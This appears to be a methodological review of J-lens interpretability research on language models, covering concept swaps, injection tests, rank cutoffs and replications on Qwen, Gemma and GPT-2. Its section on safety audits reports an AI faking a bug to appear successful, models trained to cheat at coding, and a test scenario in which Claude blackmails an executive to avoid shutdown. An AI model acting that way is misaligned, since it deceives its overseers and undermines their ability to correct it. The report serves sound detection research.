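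The probability of 0.001 is also an assumption. If every word in a vocabulary of 150,000 were equally likely to rank first, an unrelated word would have about a 0.3% chance of ranking first in at least one of the 500 cells. But some words turn up far more often than that. In a different experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used a prompt about implanted thoughts and noticed "elephant" among the top words at a comma before they had implanted anything. A researcher testing for "elephant" on that prompt could have recorded a hit without implanting anything.

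The practical solution is to measure the rate of lucky hits by running the same search on prompts where the target has no reason to appear, as the no-instruction condition does. That condition has the same correlations between cells and the same oddities in the vocabulary, yet its hit rate was near zero, so luck can't explain the hits under "think about X". The number of trials determines how far above zero the true rate could still be. If 40 trials produce no hits, a true rate of up to about 7% is still compatible with the data.

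The study's most striking use of such a rule includes this kind of control. The researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied the painting sentence, and "damn" appeared in the lists. They then tested 40 concepts, counting a word if it made the top 5 at any copied token in the middle and later layers. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. In the base model, which hadn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. When the instruction was to think about the concept, neither kind of word appeared in either model. The same counting rule applied in every condition, so its leniency doesn't explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the words might be a response to the instruction itself rather than to a failure to follow it.

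A generous counting rule can also change the size of an estimate. In an experiment on capacity, Claude read lists of 80 unrelated words, and the researchers counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in a middle band. By this count, about six of the words it had read were present at any one time, compared with one or two at a single layer. The researchers suggest that different layers hold different concepts, which would make six a fair total. They also plotted results for a range of cutoffs, with words absent from the prompt as controls, and the main pattern held.

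### Replacing one concept with another

Many of the pooled tests intervene on the model instead of only reading the lists. In the simplest one, Claude thinks of a sport and then names it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" is near the top of the J-lens list. When the researchers replace the "Soccer" direction in the hidden states with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, Claude answers "Rugby".

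They repeated this with 14 categories, always choosing a replacement that wasn't among Claude's ten most likely answers before the swap. A trial succeeded if the replacement reached the top 5 of the model's output, so this cutoff applies to the model's ranking of answers, not the lens's. Swapping J-lens directions succeeded on 88% of trials.

The researchers also tested whether swaps would work with any representation of the concept. They made a vector for each concept by averaging out what was common to many "Tell me about…" prompts, leaving what was specific to that concept. They then split the vector into a part built from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded on 5%. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space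 at later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

The published rates come with 95% Wilson intervals, which show the range of true success rates compatible with the data. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

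One success in one trial gives an interval of 21% to 100% for the success rate, so the change from soccer to rugby would, on its own, be compatible with a method that usually fails.

The formula applies to independent trials, but trials within a category may succeed or fail together, so Gurnee and colleagues also plot the rate for each category. In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the capital, language and continent of France, and the answers changed accordingly. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same method succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, or 40% (Wilson interval 33% to 47%). But it succeeded on 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers, and both rates fall outside that interval. Doubling the strength of the intervention raised the total number of successes to 101.

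Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, uses France and China as its example. It is accurate, but it comes from the category where the method nearly always works. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already only weakly present in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match the J-lens directions for number words.

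In the spider question, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer to 6. Similar replacements on 50 two-step questions produced the intended answer on 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results are strong evidence that the intervention often works on all three models, but weaker evidence that it works better on the larger ones. If each question had one independent trial, the difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of nearly 10 points. Comparing the models question by question might be more precise, since they answered the same questions.

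The researchers again compared replacing the J-lens part of a representation with replacing the remainder, this time on 90 two-step questions. Replacing the J-lens part succeeded 61% of the time (Wilson interval about 51–71%), and replacing the remainder succeeded 28% of the time (about 20–38%). The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. The pooled data support a claim about the difference between the two parts, which a single successful replacement couldn't do.

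### One hundred injected concepts

The injection test adapts a protocol from earlier research on introspection. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, added a J-lens direction to the hidden states of the user's message, and asked what it noticed. When they injected "lightning", Claude reported lightning, and only at the point in its answer where it named the thought.

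Anthropic ran the injection experiment for 100 concepts at various strengths. They measured the reciprocal rank of the injected word among Claude's possible outputs, which is 1 for rank 1, 0.5 for rank 2 and 0.1 for rank 10. They plotted the median and the range of the middle half of the concepts, which avoids a single cutoff and shows how much concepts differ. Claude reported the injected concept in most trials, so the pooled trials support the statement in Anthropic's summary that the result "held across many injected concepts".

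The effect is still far from universal. In a follow-up, the intact model's reporting rate was 54%. Attention heads move information from one token to another. When the researchers switched off 1% of the heads in the relevant layers, chosen because they seemed to copy J-space content between positions, the rate fell to 9%. None of five random sets of the same size caused such a drop when switched off.

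In one comparison in this experiment, the researchers again take the best of several results, reporting each kind of injected direction at the strength that worked best. This somewhat inflates the result for every kind, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. But they searched over strengths for the part outside the J-space too, and it still produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

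### Changing the lens

In another appendix, Gurnee and colleagues varied the choices behind the J-lens. They fitted it on between one and a thousand texts and tested it on six sets of prompts with known unstated intermediates. An intermediate counted as found if it ranked in the top $k$ at any layer, at one position chosen in advance. They combined the results for a range of $k$, so the score did not depend on a single cutoff.

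With as few as ten texts, the J-lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, a readout trained to predict the model's final output. More texts improved it modestly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another invited commentator, also considers ten texts of 128 tokens enough for good results.

The researchers also tried five recipes for the Jacobian, each with a mean and a median. For example, a recipe can measure a nudge's effect only at the same position or only at later ones, or hold attention fixed so that the nudge can't change which tokens the model attends to. The default for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the lists. The recipes performed similarly overall, though the default was slightly better at finding intermediates. Holding attention fixed sometimes strengthened the effect of interventions.

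Gurnee and colleagues describe their qualitative results as robust to these choices. Their measurements support this for averages over many prompts, but two lenses with the same average can differ on individual items. If each finds 80 of 100 intermediates, they could differ on as many as 40. Changing the lens could therefore reduce the three positions for "adjective" to none without changing the pooled score. The appendix doesn't include reruns of the six paired-question passages with different lenses.

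### Transcripts from safety audits

The claims about safety audits rely more on individual cases. Four of these cases come from tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, Claude fails to find a bug in some code and decides to insert a fake one. "Panic" appears in the J-lens list at the comma where Claude changes course, and "fake" appears at the verb "add", before Claude has written anything about deception. These words fit the events well, but a long transcript has thousands of cells, and the researchers don't report how often "panic" appears when Claude is working honestly. They limit their conclusion to the cases they examined and don't claim that the lens would reveal every such plan.

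Anthropic's 2026 workspace study included a controlled test on models that the company had deliberately trained to cheat at coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the researchers counted how often a fixed set of words, including "fake", "trick" and "secretly", appeared in the top 10. At the start of the response, the words appeared often in the models trained to cheat and hardly ever in the comparison model. This supports a claim about those models on similar prompts, but it doesn't show how often an alarming word in an ordinary audit would be a false alarm.

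In another test, Claude was placed in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", whose presence seemed to show that Claude had recognised the test. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 rollouts to 13 of 180 (7%). The 180 rollouts came from only six prompts, with 30 rollouts each. The 13 attempts would support a broader conclusion if they were spread over all six prompts than if they all came from one, and the researchers plot the rate for each prompt.

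The researchers also acknowledge that the top words at some layers and positions make no sense to them. They don't know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

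## The Eiffel Tower prompt on four small open models

Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders who want to repeat its workspace experiments have to use other models. *JLence*, a code repository with a page of results, is one such attempt. It has not been peer reviewed. In 2026 a GitHub user called avalur wrote the J-lens from scratch and ran it on a Mac with four open models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Google's Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. The number before the "b" is the model's approximate size, in billions of adjustable values.

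On all four models, the code's checks show that setting the Jacobian to the identity matrix gives exactly the logit lens, and that the Jacobian agrees with a direct numerical estimate to within about 2%. A bug in the lens is therefore unlikely to explain the results below.

The prompt and the two Qwen models come from a blog post, *The Model's Inner Stage*, in which Goltsev (2026) asked the models for the capital of "the country where the Eiffel Tower is located". So the reproduction is independent of Anthropic, but its only prompt is borrowed from the post. *JLence* credits the post to Nikolenko, but the results it quotes match Goltsev's.

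### One set of ranks, three cutoffs

The measure is the rank of "Paris" at each layer. *JLence* numbers the top rank 0, but the third column renumbers its J-lens ranks to start from 1.

| Model | J-lens rank as reported | Counting from 1 | Layers | Logit-lens rank in the middle layers, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 | 3–5 | 7–13 | 173–7,962 |
| Gemma-2-2b | about 89 | about 90 | 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 |
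| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 | 12–62 | 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0 | 1 | 25 | 4,000–150,000 |

Here are the same J-lens ranks under three cutoffs.

| Model | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | present | present | present |
| Gemma-2-2b | present | absent | absent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | present | depends on the layer | absent |
| Gemma-2-9b | present | present | present |

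With a top-100 cutoff, the J-lens picks up the answer mid-network on every model tested. With a top-10 cutoff, it does so only on the smallest and largest models, which would probably have led someone to look for a reason why medium-sized models differ. With a top-50 cutoff, the result for Qwen2.5-7B changes somewhere between layers 8 and 10.

Another problem is that the results come from different relative depths. The Gemma-2-9b result comes from layer 25 of 42, while the others come from the first half of the network. The table could look rather different if *JLence* had fixed one relative depth in advance for all four models.

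The gap to the logit lens is much more robust. In the middle layers, the logit lens never ranks "Paris" better than 173 on any of the four models, so it fails at every cutoff from 1 to 100. The gap is narrowest on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a top-200 cutoff would let the logit lens pass at its best layer, and very large on Qwen2.5-7B. On the idealised list from the worked example, ranks 12 and 62 are only about 0.4 standard deviations apart in score, whereas ranks 62 and 50,000 are about 2.9 apart. A cutoff can easily fall between 12 and 62, but only a very unusual one would pass both 62 and 50,000.

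The J-lens's lead over the logit lens depends on the rank cutoff. *JLence* reports that the J-lens gets "Paris" into the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers before the logit lens does. The 26-layer lead is almost certainly on Gemma-2-9b, because on the other models the logit lens starts to work by about layer 22, too early for a lead that large. But at a cutoff of rank 1, the lead on Gemma-2-9b is six layers.

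### The tower is in Paris

Because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a model that merely associates the tower with its city could produce the same early "Paris" ranks as one that works out the country and then its capital. Goltsev's results for Qwen2.5-7B fit the simple association quite well, because "Paris" appears directly above the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", in Chinese from layer 8 onward.

"France" would be a better target. *JLence* reports it in first place at layer 6 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, just before the layers where "Paris" ranks high, and in second to fourth place from layer 25 to layer 40 on Gemma-2-9b. On Qwen2.5-7B, Goltsev did not find "France" at the prompt's last token, where the list was full of "____". He attributes this to training on fill-in-the-blank exam questions. Control words would also help. On the smaller Qwen model, Goltsev saw "Rome" close behind "Paris" and "France", so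 some of the signal may come from the word "capital" rather than the tower.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, avoided the problem by asking about the Sydney Opera House, which isn't in Australia's capital. They also ran a larger test on Gemma-3-4B-it, with prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of the state or country containing it. The model correctly answered 25 questions about American states and 30 about countries. The J-lens showed the state before the capital at the last token for 92% of the state questions. The capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier for 77% of the country questions, which is what a memorised link from city to capital would produce. The Eiffel prompt is much more like the country questions.

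The lens may also show a word at a token where the model doesn't use it. For the question about the state containing Dallas, the lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the last token. Across 40 pairs of American questions, replacing the state at the city's token produced the new state's capital 92% of the time, compared with at most 8% when the replacement was made at the last token. The Eiffel Tower results don't include a replacement test, so the ranks don't show whether the models use the word where it appears.

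### Replacing France, with Germany as the control

*JLence* did intervene in a different experiment, which copies Anthropic's replacement of "France" with "China". It tests whether the edit changes facts about France and leaves facts about other countries unchanged, but Germany is the only other country it includes.

Zahedi and colleagues write a swap of this kind as

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d_F)\,\hat d_F + s\,|h \cdot \hat d_F|\,\hat d_C,$$

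where $\hat d_F$ and $\hat d_C$ are the J-lens directions for "France" and "China", scaled to length 1, and $s$ is the strength. The inner product $h \cdot \hat d_F$ measures how much "France" the hidden state contains. The edit removes that amount and adds $s$ times as much "China".

The formula doesn't depend on which country the prompt is about. If a hidden state for Germany also points partly along the "France" direction, the edit will write "China" into it as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the France prompt has 10 units along that direction, the Germany prompt has 6, and 8 units of "China" are enough to change the answer. At strength 1, France flips and Germany doesn't, so the edit looks selective. At strength 2, the Germany prompt receives 12 units and flips too, so the control fails even though the model hasn't changed.

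These are the reported results, as probabilities of the next word. The suffix "-it" marks a version that Google trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | "France is on the continent of…", after the swap | "The capital of Germany is…" | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Asia" 0.70 | "Berlin" falls from 0.48 to 0.008 | breaks |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Asia" 0.90 | "Beijing" about 0.005 after the swap | holds |
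| Gemma-2-9b-it | "Asia" 0.96 | "Berlin" 0.58 before, "Beijing" 0.72 after | breaks |

On Gemma-2-9b-it, the swap made "Beijing" more likely as the capital of Germany (0.72) than as the capital of France (0.42). *JLence* concludes that the edit turns any European country into China. That may be right, but Germany alone can't establish it, because an edit that also turned Brazil or Kenya into China would have given the same table.

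The measure also changes from row to row. "Berlin" can become less likely because "Beijing" has replaced it or because the edit has damaged the sentence, so the comparison needs the probabilities of both words before and after the edit on every model.

### A trend through two models

Goltsev had run the same swap on the two Qwen models. On the smaller one, "Berlin" fell to 0.006. On the larger one, "Berlin" stayed the top answer and "Beijing" was at about 0.002. He wrote that the swap had become stronger and more selective at 7B. *JLence* reports nearly the same numbers and describes them as reproducing selectivity that depends on scale. It reproduced the two measurements but added no support for the trend, because it used the same models and the same control country.

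Two different results on two models of different sizes always form a trend of some kind. Suppose that size is irrelevant and the control holds on each model with probability one half, independently. Arrange $k$ models by size. The chance of a clean step, in which the control breaks on every model up to some size and holds on every larger one, is

$$\frac{k-1}{2^k},$$

because there are $k-1$ places for the step and $2^k$ equally likely patterns. That is 25% for two models, still 25% for three, and 19% for four. It drops below 5% only with seven.

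Gemma-2-9b-it then gave the pattern break, hold, break. This removes the reason for believing that selectivity generally grows with model size, which was based on only two data points. Selectivity could still grow with size among Qwen models, since Gemma isn't one.

Another two-model trend held up better. Goltsev and *JLence* both measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did at least as well as the J-lens, while at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B the J-lens led by 0.107 to 0.027. The J-lens also led on Gemma-2-9b, at 0.11–0.14 against 0.06–0.08, though by a smaller factor. The Qwen results alone could not have shown which of the two trends would last.

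### Four things that changed along with size

The third model differed from the first two in more than its size.

Model family is the obvious difference. Qwen and Gemma have different vocabularies, designs and training data, and *JLence* reports the swap on only one Gemma model.

The published commands run the Eiffel test on instruction-tuned Qwen models but on the base version of Gemma-2-9b, so any difference between the two families' results could come from instruction tuning, model family, or both. The swap command uses Gemma-2-9b-it, the instruction-tuned version. "Gemma-2-9b" therefore refers to different models in the two experiments, and the sharp Eiffel result is weak evidence about the broken control.

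The layer band also changed. *JLence* edited layers 9 to 19 on the Qwen models and 14 to 29 on the larger Gemma. Each band covers nearly two fifths of the network, but the first applies the edit at 11 consecutive layers and the second at 16. The number of edits could matter a good deal. Lin and Chanin (2026) noticed in *Welcome to the J-Space* that smaller models were easy to "oversteer" and needed swaps at fewer layers. Perhaps the control broke on Qwen2.5-1.5B because 11 layers were too many for it.

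Swap strength also affects these results. The example commands use strengths of 1, 2 and 4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and don't set one for Gemma-2-9b-it. In Goltsev's runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the control held over a wide range of strengths, so that result probably isn't due to a lucky choice of strength. There is no comparable range for the Gemma model.

Each question needs its own set of items.

| Question | Items that would settle it |
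|---|---|
| Does the model work out the country first? | Several dozen landmarks outside their country's capital, with the country as the target and other countries as control words, followed by swaps of the country |
| Does selectivity grow with size? | Every swap among a dozen countries, with the other ten as controls each time, on several sizes within each of several families |
| Does instruction tuning matter? | The same country items on the base and tuned versions of each model |
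| Do the layer band and strength matter? | The same country items over a grid of bands and strengths, with models compared at the settings where each flips, say, 80% of the prompts it should |

A dozen countries give 132 ordered swaps. With four questions per country, each swap has 4 prompts that should change and 40, about the other ten countries, that shouldn't. That makes 5,808 runs per model at one setting. The ten control countries would include both neighbours and distant countries, so the results would show whether an edit to France affects only France, other European countries too, or every country. The band and strength should be chosen on one half of the swaps and scored on the other. When Zahedi and colleagues checked their choice of layer this way, their success rates changed by at most 5 percentage points.

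*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) provides a precedent for the choice of models. It compares J-lens results on three sizes of model from each of three families that handle both images and text. A difference that appears within every family is hard to attribute to differences between families. Lin and Chanin offer ready-made lenses for 36 models, so obtaining lenses needn't take much work.

### The selectivity test that failed

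*JLence* counts five of Anthropic's six headline findings as reproduced, including the France swap. The sixth is a broader kind of selectivity, in which interfering with Claude's J-space impaired flexible reasoning but mostly spared routine tasks such as continuing a text. *JLence* tested for this selectivity in several ways and didn't find it.

One test replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model output "French", as Claude had. Unlike Claude, it also continued the passage in fluent French. On the 9B model, agreement with the original continuation fell from 100% to 24%.

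In another test, *JLence* removed the most active J-lens directions at each position from the two Qwen models as they wrote their answers. The models could still reason, and their reasoning sometimes improved because the edit removed their habit of writing "____". Removing the same number of random directions did at least as much damage.

The clearest numbers come from Gemma-2-9b-it. *JLence* removed a fixed set of 40 directions that summarise the J-space at layers 15 to 32 of this model, and compared this with removing a random subspace of the same size.

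| Removed | Loss in multi-step reasoning | Loss in automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 J-space directions | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random subspace | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The second row suggests that any removal of that size would damage reasoning about as much as removing the J-space did. Without that row, the result would have passed for a successful replication, because reasoning lost twice as much as automatic tasks. *JLence* interprets the smaller loss on automatic tasks as a sign that removing the J-space is gentler, not better targeted.

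The control row is surprising, however, because scores fell by 42.9% on easy tasks and by less on hard ones. Gemma-2-9b's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so removing 40 directions drawn purely at random would remove on average only 40/3,584, or about 1%, of a state's squared length. The scores may be noisy, or this particular subspace may have been unusually harmful to remove, and a single draw can't distinguish these explanations. *DV-Lens* (2026), a study of edits to model weights, acknowledges that its single random draw doesn't measure how much results vary between draws. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), on models trained in two languages, averages over five random subspaces. Five draws here would show whether 42.9% is typical.

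*JLence* attributes the failure to scale and method: Claude is far larger, and Anthropic picked its directions separately for each input. The difference in method doesn't explain the Qwen results, because those tests also picked directions for each input. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, and the published *JLence* command for Qwen2.5-7B removes twelve. Size could still explain the failure, but when *JLence* calls selectivity "a large-model effect", it again generalizes from two cases, small open models and Claude. These differ in family and training as well as size, so a large open model put through the same tests would be a better comparison than Claude.

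## Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen 3.6 27B that reached different verdicts

Two further attempts to repeat Anthropic's work came to opposite conclusions in 2026. One author, a self-described beginner, fitted the J-lens to two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's family of small models from 2019, and concluded that it doesn't work on either. Neel Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted it to Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.6 27B and concluded that the core claims hold. They disagree mostly because the two attempts measured different things. A single unlucky prompt can't explain the disagreement, because both attempts used sets of prompts, whereas the Eiffel Tower test in *JLence* used only one.

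### Sixty prompts on GPT-2

The GPT-2 author took 60 prompts not used to fit the lens. For each one, the target was the token that GPT-2 ranked first as the next token. The author looked up the target's rank under both lenses at every layer except the last and compared the medians. The two lenses agree at the last layer because the Jacobian there is the identity matrix, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes.

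The J-lens lost at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and, by the author's count, at 22 of the 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The one win was at the first layer of the medium model, where the post gives the J-lens a rank of 221 and the logit lens a rank of 220. But a lower rank is better, so on these numbers the J-lens lost there too, and the count should be 0 of 23. If the author transposed the two numbers, the J-lens did win, by one place in a vocabulary of 50,257. On a list with normally distributed scores, as in the worked example, neighbouring words at that depth are about 0.0015 standard deviations apart. (The post appears to count ranks from 0, so each of its figures is one lower than in a count from 1.)

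The size of the gap between the two lenses is a better guide to how secure the result is than the number of layers. The author tested every layer on the same 60 prompts, and neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so eleven losses aren't eleven independent pieces of evidence. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands at early layers and fell to between 5 and 38 only in the last two. After a refit, the J-lens's median at the first layer was 11,184, which is far from a cutoff and about 2.4 standard deviations below rank 43 on the idealised list.

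A bug is unlikely to be the cause. The author's code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the Jacobian was set to the identity matrix, and its gradients matched a numerical check to within one part in a million.

The fit is more open to question. Using 150 texts instead of 30 changed little, but leaving out the first tokens of each text mattered a lot. The J-lens's median rank, averaged over the early layers, was 8,320 with no tokens left out, 1,937 with 16 left out, and 408 with 32 left out. It was still falling at the largest setting the author tried, so a better-fitted lens might do better, although 408 is far behind the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they left out early tokens on Claude, so the effect of this setting evidently depends on the model.

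### Ranks that follow word frequency

The logit lens's median rank of 43 at the first layer of GPT-2 small is largely an artefact. A rank that good is odd at a layer where the model has done almost no computation.

GPT-2's final normalization step rescales the hidden state and then adds a fixed vector $\beta$. If $\hat h$ is the rescaled state and $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, the score is

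$$s_w = \langle u_w, \hat h \rangle + \langle u_w, \beta \rangle.$$

The second term is the same for every prompt. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, its correlation with the logarithm of the token's frequency was 0.656, so common tokens start with an advantage. GPT-2 often predicts common tokens, so a readout can rank those predictions high without using the prompt.

A fixed list of tokens in order of frequency would give the next token a median rank of roughly 170 out of 50,257. This estimate assumes that the $r$-th most common token occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/r$, a fair approximation for English, so that the 170 most common tokens make up about half of a text. The list would do better on GPT-2's own predictions if these favour common tokens more strongly than real text does.

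When the author subtracted the fixed frequency term, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer went from 43 to 910. With a top-100 cutoff, this would have changed the verdict on the median prompt from "present" to "absent". The J-lens's median rank went from 2,759 to 40,992, which is worse than the rank of about 25,000 expected from a random ordering. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so the frequency term improved both lenses' ranks but didn't determine which lens did better.

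A second artefact briefly made the J-lens the winner. To test whether a few strong entries in the Jacobian carried the useful structure, the author set all but the largest 1% to zero. The J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and the top five were all filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2's hidden states are known to take extreme values. With little else left in the matrix, $J_\ell h$ probably pointed in much the same direction for every prompt. The lens had become close to a fixed list of common tokens, which scores well on this measure.

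The author noticed this by reading the top words. Scoring the frequency list as a third lens on the same prompts would have revealed it automatically. If a readout can't beat that list, its ranks are no evidence that it recovers anything from the hidden state. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* used a comparable control on another task, detecting when a model silently followed a hint. A detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, and one based on weighted word counts scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

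### Is the next word a fair target?

Anthropic had already run a similar comparison on Claude, with a similar result. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares how well three lenses match the model's next-token predictions. The tuned lens, which is trained for this purpose, does best, and the J-lens does worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens's poor predictions "a feature rather than a defect". The order reverses on the six sets of prompts with unstated intermediates.

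Their example is a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The tuned lens predicts the answer early and accurately, ranking "red" first from layer 38 onward. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". It scores lower on a test of next-word recovery at the layers where "Mars" ranks first, even though it is meant to show words like "Mars".

The J-lens does badly on such a test because its average also covers effects on later positions. According to Nanda's review, single-position versions of the J-lens are only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediates, so most of the J-lens's advantage comes from the later positions. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognise dangerous requests, therefore warns against reading the J-lens's output as a prediction of the next token.

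This defence is limited, because a matrix of random numbers would also predict the next token badly. A good J-lens and a useless one can both fail this test, so the evidence for the lens has to come from elsewhere.

The GPT-2 replication also included a second test that looks fairer. It measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The J-lens was worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000.) This is stronger evidence against the J-lens than the next-word test, because the lens is supposed to pick up effects on later text.

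Scoring a lens on the next five tokens still doesn't test whether it shows intermediates. In most texts, those tokens are mostly words like "of" and "the". A lens that shows "spider" while the text continues with "has a total of eight" gets no credit for "spider". Log probability is also a harsh measure for an uncalibrated readout, since a lens can rank the right token second and still give it almost no probability.

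On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens's deficits at the five distances were 4.97, 6.75, 7.24, 7.18 and 7.28 nats. They mostly grew with distance, but all were smaller than the 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small. This runs against the author's view that the J-lens's disadvantage grows with model size, although two sizes can't establish a trend in either direction.

It is also hard to show an improvement on the logit lens in GPT-2, because the logit lens works unusually well there. Someone comparing the two lenses on BLOOM, where the logit lens fails, could probably report a large advantage for the J-lens, but that result would be no more general than the one on GPT-2.

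An engineer who fitted a J-lens to GPT-2 medium to measure its overhead also found that it trailed the logit lens on next-token prediction. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, to give $J_\ell + \lambda I$, closed the gap. Part of that recovery is automatic because normalization removes overall scale, so the mixture approaches the logit lens as $\lambda$ grows. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, and convergence to the logit lens can't explain a score above it. The lead is small, and the engineer cautions that some samples had only 32 items.

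*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the lenses on a target better suited to the J-lens, information that the open model Minerva-7B seemed to have but left out of its answers. In one comparison, the two lenses disagreed on four prompts, and the J-lens found the target each time. If neither lens were better, a 4–0 result in either direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The paper says that this doesn't establish a difference. Getting below 5% would have required at least six disagreements, all favoring the same lens.

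### Nine results on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia fitted their lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens each. They measured effects at the second-to-last layer and skipped the first four tokens of each text, where the hidden states were unusually large. They had to write new test prompts to suit Qwen. They used the logit lens as one baseline. For two others, they used the J-lens to look up or swap a different word, either the Chinese word for the intermediate or the final answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the results as follows.

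| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| English concepts behind prompts in other languages | replicated, both when reading the concept and when swapping it |
| The correct spelling of a misspelled word | replicated |
| An unnamed concept that a passage evokes | poor scores, but counted as replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | moderate success |
| Reports of what the model is thinking of | swaps had a weak but positive effect |
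| Groups of similar layers | similar pattern, less clean |
| Two-step factual questions | weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | failed |
| Arithmetic | failed |

Whether these results count as a replication depends on the claim being tested. Nanda considers the core claim to be that models keep intermediate variables in a kind of working memory that the J-lens can partly read, and two or three clear successes may be enough to support that. If the claim is instead that all six of Anthropic's tests for intermediates carry over to another model, the results are two successes, two failures and two arguable cases.

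The third row shows that a verdict can depend on which words count as correct. The prompts evoked a concept without naming it, and the team accepted only one word for each. For example, a passage with lilies, a hearse and people in black might have "funeral" as its target. If the lens ranked "mourning", "grief" and "burial" at the top and "funeral" at rank 60, the prompt would count as a miss. The researchers looked through examples and found relevant words ranking well above others, so they judged the replication a success. That judgement is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the scores. They would not have needed it if they had fixed a longer list of accepted words beforehand.

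Nanda suggests that the two failures came from mistakes by the experimenters or the limits of a weaker model. Both are plausible, and the second is easy to check. If Qwen gets the sums right in one pass and finishes its couplets with the right rhyme, weak ability isn't the reason. The arithmetic failure could also come from tokenization, because many models split numbers into single digits, so an intermediate such as 22 has no token of its own for the J-lens to rank.

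### Swapping the answer instead of the intermediate

The result for two-step questions looked weak but real until the team tried one of the baselines. In the review's example, "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate answer is France and the final answer is Paris. If replacing "France" with "Italy" in the hidden states makes the model answer "Rome", the model seems to work out the country first and then look up its capital.

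But the model might represent Paris as something like France plus a general "capital city" direction $c$, and Rome as Italy plus the same $c$. Replacing Paris with Rome then changes the hidden state by

$$(\text{Italy} + c) - (\text{France} + c) = \text{Italy} - \text{France},$$

which is exactly the change that replacing France with Italy makes. The swap would succeed even if the model had never identified the country as a separate step. It might simply combine a general association with France, triggered by "champagne", with the request for a capital.

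The two accounts make different predictions about swapping the answer directly. If the model computes France first and Paris later, some layers should already use France before Paris is present. At those layers, swapping the country should work better than swapping the answer. Anthropic found this pattern on Claude. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, which made the original swaps much weaker evidence for a two-step process.

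Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. Qwen could answer only fairly easy ones, and these involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. In Zahedi and colleagues' results on Gemma, the capital usually appeared no later than the country, which suggests a similar shortcut.

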